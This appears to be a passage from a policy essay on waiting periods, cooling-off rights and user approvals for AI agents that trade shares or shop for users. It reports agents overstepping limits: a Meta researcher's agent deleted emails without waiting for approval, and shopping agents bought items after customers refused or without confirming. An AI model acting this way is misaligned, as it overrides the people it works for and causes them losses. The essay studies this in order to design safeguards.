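Executives wait once, after adopting a trading plan, and then the trades go ahead without further delay. An operator with its own trading desk could similarly fix its trades 30 days in advance, before most of its users' requests existed. But the right waiting period is harder to choose for an operator than for executives, whose inside information often becomes public in the next quarterly report. Knowing that an agent is about to place an order is useful for minutes, while an instruction to buy a share if it falls to $9.50 might stay open for months. Thirty days would be far longer than necessary in the first case and perhaps too short in the second.

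Proskauer also notes that changing a formula or algorithm that affects a plan's trades starts a new waiting period. If an executive let a language model run the plan, it would be unclear whether a developer's update to the model counted as such a change.

Many fund companies impose a blackout period that forbids portfolio managers to personally trade a share within seven days of the fund's own trade in it. An advisory group of the Investment Company Institute recommended that length in 1994. Robinhood's pre-release *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees testing its in-app agent. It makes them responsible for configuring the agent so that even its autonomous trades comply with their blackout and holding periods. Robinhood accepts no obligation to build those limits into the agent, although a broker's software could easily block a trade in a restricted share.

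A blackout would also work on an operator, but for a large one it would amount to the ban, discussed earlier, on trading for itself. If users' agents traded 3,000 different stocks in a week, the operator could hardly trade anything without breaking a seven-day blackout.

### Quiet periods for research analysts

A brokerage that helps a company sell shares has a reason to publish flattering research about it. This influence became obvious in the late 1990s, and US rules began to require a quiet period after an offering, during which the brokerage could not publish research on the company. After an initial public offering, the period used to be 40 days for the firms managing it and 25 days for other participating firms, according to Mondaq. FINRA's Rule 2241 now requires 10 days after an initial offering for participating firms and 3 days after a later offering for the firms managing it, according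 to JD Supra. Offerings by emerging growth companies, a category that includes most companies going public, have no quiet period. FINRA also removed the quiet periods for research on investment funds in 2019 (*Regulatory Notice 19-32*).

An agent could observe a quiet period fairly easily. It would decline to recommend a company's shares for ten days after its operator helped sell them, but would still carry out an order the user had fully specified. The current rule might not require this, because it exempts communications sent to fewer than 15 people, and an agent's answer usually goes to one person.

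Quiet periods suit conflicts that fade after a particular event. Payment for order flow and referral fees create ongoing conflicts, so an agent that had to stay silent while its operator had such a conflict would never recommend anything.

### Time for a buyer to reconsider

The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room. The FTC presents the rule as a remedy for high-pressure selling. The rule excludes sales under $25 at home and under $130 at temporary locations. It also generally excludes online purchases, insurance and securities (UpCounsel), so it would not help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing on a website. The European Union gives buyers 14 days to return most goods they order online, which would usually include goods ordered by an agent.

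State insurance laws give buyers of life insurance and annuities a "free look", commonly 10 to 30 days in which they can cancel. This would be hard to copy for shares, because buyers could cancel for a full refund if the price fell and keep the shares if it rose. The EU's law on crypto assets avoids this problem. It gives some buyers 14 days to withdraw, but not if the asset already trades on a platform, according to Shoosmiths. Some states let insurers refund the current value of a variable annuity instead of the purchase price. For shares, that rule would give buyers little more than a right to sell without a fee.

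Since October 2023, crypto firms in Britain have had to wait at least 24 hours after a new customer asks to see an investment offer before showing it (PwC). The FCA's Sheldon Mills said research showed that many people regretted hasty decisions (Blockworks, *UK Regulator's New Crypto Rules Include 'Cooling-off Period' for Investors*). The delay applies only when someone first invests with a firm, which makes it a better model for agents than a delay on every trade. A broker could require a day's wait when a user first turns off approvals, and again when the user gives the agent a very different strategy. After each wait, the agent could trade without further delay, as under the executive's plan.

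### What a delay costs

Suppose an agent is about to buy $1,000 of a stock that has just dropped, because its user expects a quick recovery. Buying now has an expected gain of $5, and waiting reduces that gain steadily to zero over a trading day of six and a half hours. One order in a hundred is wrong, perhaps because the agent picked a company with a similar name. A wrong order costs $200 on average, so the expected loss from errors is $2 per order.

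A check is worth having if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *d* + *a*,

where *p* is the chance that the order is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *s* is the share of wrong orders the check stops, *d* is the value lost by waiting, and *a* is the value of the user's time. The table compares three checks on this trade and on a long-term purchase of an index fund, where waiting costs only about 24 cents a day in expected return. It values the user's time at $18 an hour. The shares of wrong orders stopped are assumptions.

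| Check | Wrong orders stopped | Loss avoided | User's time | Net benefit, quick trade | Net benefit, long-term purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 5 seconds | 50% | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| User glances at the order after 10 minutes | 30% | $0.60 | $0.15 | $0.32 | $0.44 |
| User studies the order after one day | 80% | $1.60 | $0.60 | −$4.00 | $0.76 |

The one-day review stops the most errors, but on the quick trade it loses the whole $5 gain to save $1.60, so even a correct order would no longer be worth placing. The delay would cause the same problem for Robinhood's sample instruction to buy a share whenever it falls 2 percent in a day.

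A five-second delay costs about a tenth of a cent here and gives software time to compare the order with the user's instructions, the account balance and the latest price. A rule that imposed the delay without an automated check would achieve almost nothing, because five seconds is too short for a person to review the order.

The results also depend on order size. If the order were for $50,000 and everything except the user's time grew in proportion, the ten-minute approval would be worth about $23 on the quick trade, and the one-day review would lose about $171.

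The effect of a delay varies just as much for purchases of goods. Robinhood advertises its credit card for agents as a way to get presale tickets, limited sneakers and restaurant tables as soon as they become available. These can sell out before the user has read a notification. Waiting a day for printer ink does almost no harm unless the printer has run out.

### What users approve, limit and cancel

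Companies that offer agents mostly use approvals, which delay an action until the user responds, instead of fixed delays. Robinhood's in-app agents need the user's approval before each trade by default, and its credit card for agents requires a monthly limit if the user chooses not to approve each purchase (*Agentic Credit Card*). Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that customers of Public, another brokerage, approve an agent before it goes live, and that Coinbase's tool for connecting outside agents has user-set limits on trade size and spending.

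Spending caps and separate accounts limit the damage from a mistake without requiring the user's attention. An agent with $500 in its own account cannot lose $5,000, as long as the account doesn't allow borrowing. But a cap does little to prevent steering, because an agent can pay $6 too much for ink every month without ever reaching a $300 limit.

Cancelling is less useful for trades than for goods. An order to buy a popular share at the market price usually goes through in less than a second, too fast to cancel, and the user can then only sell the share at its current price. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Under its agreement for employee testers, automated tasks could run as often as every minute, and pausing a task did not cancel or reverse orders Robinhood had already received.

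If an agent buys goods, the user can usually ask the shop for a refund. Robinhood tells holders of another of its cards that a refund can take up to 15 business days, after which they can dispute the charge. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, but an agent's purchase may not count as unauthorized if the user gave it the card. Robinhood's terms make the user responsible for such purchases.

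Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent before certain high-stakes actions, where mistakes are severe and hard to reverse. They reject a general requirement for human approval because it would undermine the purpose of agents. However, they would also let lawmakers require consent across sensitive domains such as financial services. Without a minimum transaction size, such a law might require a user to approve every $20 index fund purchase, which is close to the general requirement they reject.

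An approval requirement also has to work when the agent ignores it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), a test of shopping agents with simulated customers, nearly 80 percent of errors at the "buy now" step were purchases that the agent made without confirming the details or after the customer had refused. The broker's or shop's own software should therefore hold the order until the user approves it, which is much stronger protection than telling the agent to ask first.

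### Whether people read approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In the largest experiment on approvals, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and changed one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

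Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. People spending their own money would probably be more careful than the testers. If they weren't, the ten-minute approval in the example would avoid 27 cents of losses per order on the quick trade but cost 28 cents.

People refused more often in a test with everyday tasks, but asking them less often did not make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and people decided on the rest. A third group first set rules for spending,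 sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when asked about it.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model screened first | User set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
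| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that set rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. It then approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. People who approved actions one by one averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Nobody was spending real money, and some people may have wanted the insurance. Yan also recruited part of the third group later, which makes its results less comparable with the others.

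A long record of approvals is not good evidence of what a user wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and recommend making it clearer whether the user can reverse an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not explain what the command would do.

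Users can also miss errors even when they are paying attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with an agent got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a shopping cart, but five of ten and ten of twelve wrong on two other tasks.

Conflicts of interest are even harder to catch at the approval stage. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the option the agent had chosen, and one said he "did not even see other ones". A user who approves printer B at $170 may never learn that printer A costs $150. An approval screen would be more useful if it showed the cheapest equivalent product and any fee the operator would receive.

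### Whether time to reconsider improves decisions

Studies suggest that buyers rarely use cooling-off rights. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), by the law professor Jeff Sovern, reports a survey in which most sellers said that buyers rarely or never cancelled. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told buyers about the right in person. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that few cancellations could mean either that the right is useless or that sellers behave better because it exists, but that cooling-off periods cost sellers little.

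Research at Deakin University in Australia suggests that the default matters more than the length of the cooling-off period. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people with a cooling-off period kept what they had chosen even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller asked them whether they still wanted to opt in. For an agent's purchases, this favours asking the user before ordering over letting them cancel afterwards, because a distracted user who doesn't reply then buys nothing. It also favours asking again before a standing instruction given months ago takes effect.

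Time may help more when it removes the pressure to follow a recommendation. In the experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain described earlier, fewer people followed an adviser's bad recommendation when they could reconsider afterwards. An agent's user has no human adviser present to disappoint, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

Many people like the idea of making others wait. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), members of the public could limit the risk that someone else took in a high-stakes decision, and some could also impose a waiting period. Those with both options used waiting periods alongside risk caps, not in place of them. This is evidence about what people consider reasonable for others, but it doesn't show whether waiting led to better choices.

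### Limiting approval to large or irreversible acts

People use agents to avoid doing every step themselves, and approvals can cancel out that benefit. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said that if he had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Too many approvals could also reduce safety. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had already seen many requests were the least likely to stop the dangerous one, so asking about $5 purchases could make a user less careful about a $5,000 one.

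Supporters of approval reply that agents can ask much less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. A shopping agent could buy returnable batteries without asking but would need approval for a non-refundable flight. A trading agent could add $20 to an index fund but would have to ask before buying an option or a large amount of a rarely traded share.

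Well-timed checks can save time. Zhou and colleagues built a model that weighs the time a user spends checking against the time needed to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred the model's intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time. The model minimizes only time, so a version for investments would have to include the money a mistake could cost.

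This reply depends on sorting actions correctly. In Yan's test, a language model that classified software tools by their consequences failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a user's "never" rule should have blocked. A dollar threshold is simpler, but an agent could split one $900 purchase into nine purchases of $100, so the threshold should also apply to the total over a day or week. Operators could still profit from small purchases that never reach the threshold. Approval mainly protects against expensive mistakes, and a ban on hidden fees or a duty of loyalty would do more about the $6 overcharge on ink.

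### A trial of different delays

A broker or shop could test how long a delay is worthwhile by randomly assigning consenting users to one of four checks: software only, immediate approval, approval after an hour, or approval after a day. It would occasionally insert a wrong order that could never reach the market or the seller, much as Anthropic changed one request in its experiment. It would record how many wrong orders each group stopped, how many good ones it refused, and how much prices moved while users waited.

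Inserting errors would make the trial much smaller. If one real order in a hundred is wrong, the company would need about 100,000 orders per group to observe 1,000 errors. With 1,000 inserted errors per group, it could measure the difference between stopping 14 percent and 30 percent of them to within about 4 percentage points. Each user should see only one or two inserted errors, at different points in their history with the agent, so that the trial also measures fatigue.

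The company would need separate results for small and large orders, and for reversible and irreversible purchases. If users stopped 30 percent of wrong orders immediately and 35 percent after a day, the longer wait would rarely be worthwhile. If they stopped 80 percent after a day, the longer wait would make sense for large purchases that can wait, such as moving a pension into a new fund. The trial should also include a group whose approval screen shows a cheaper equivalent, since better information might improve decisions more than extra time.
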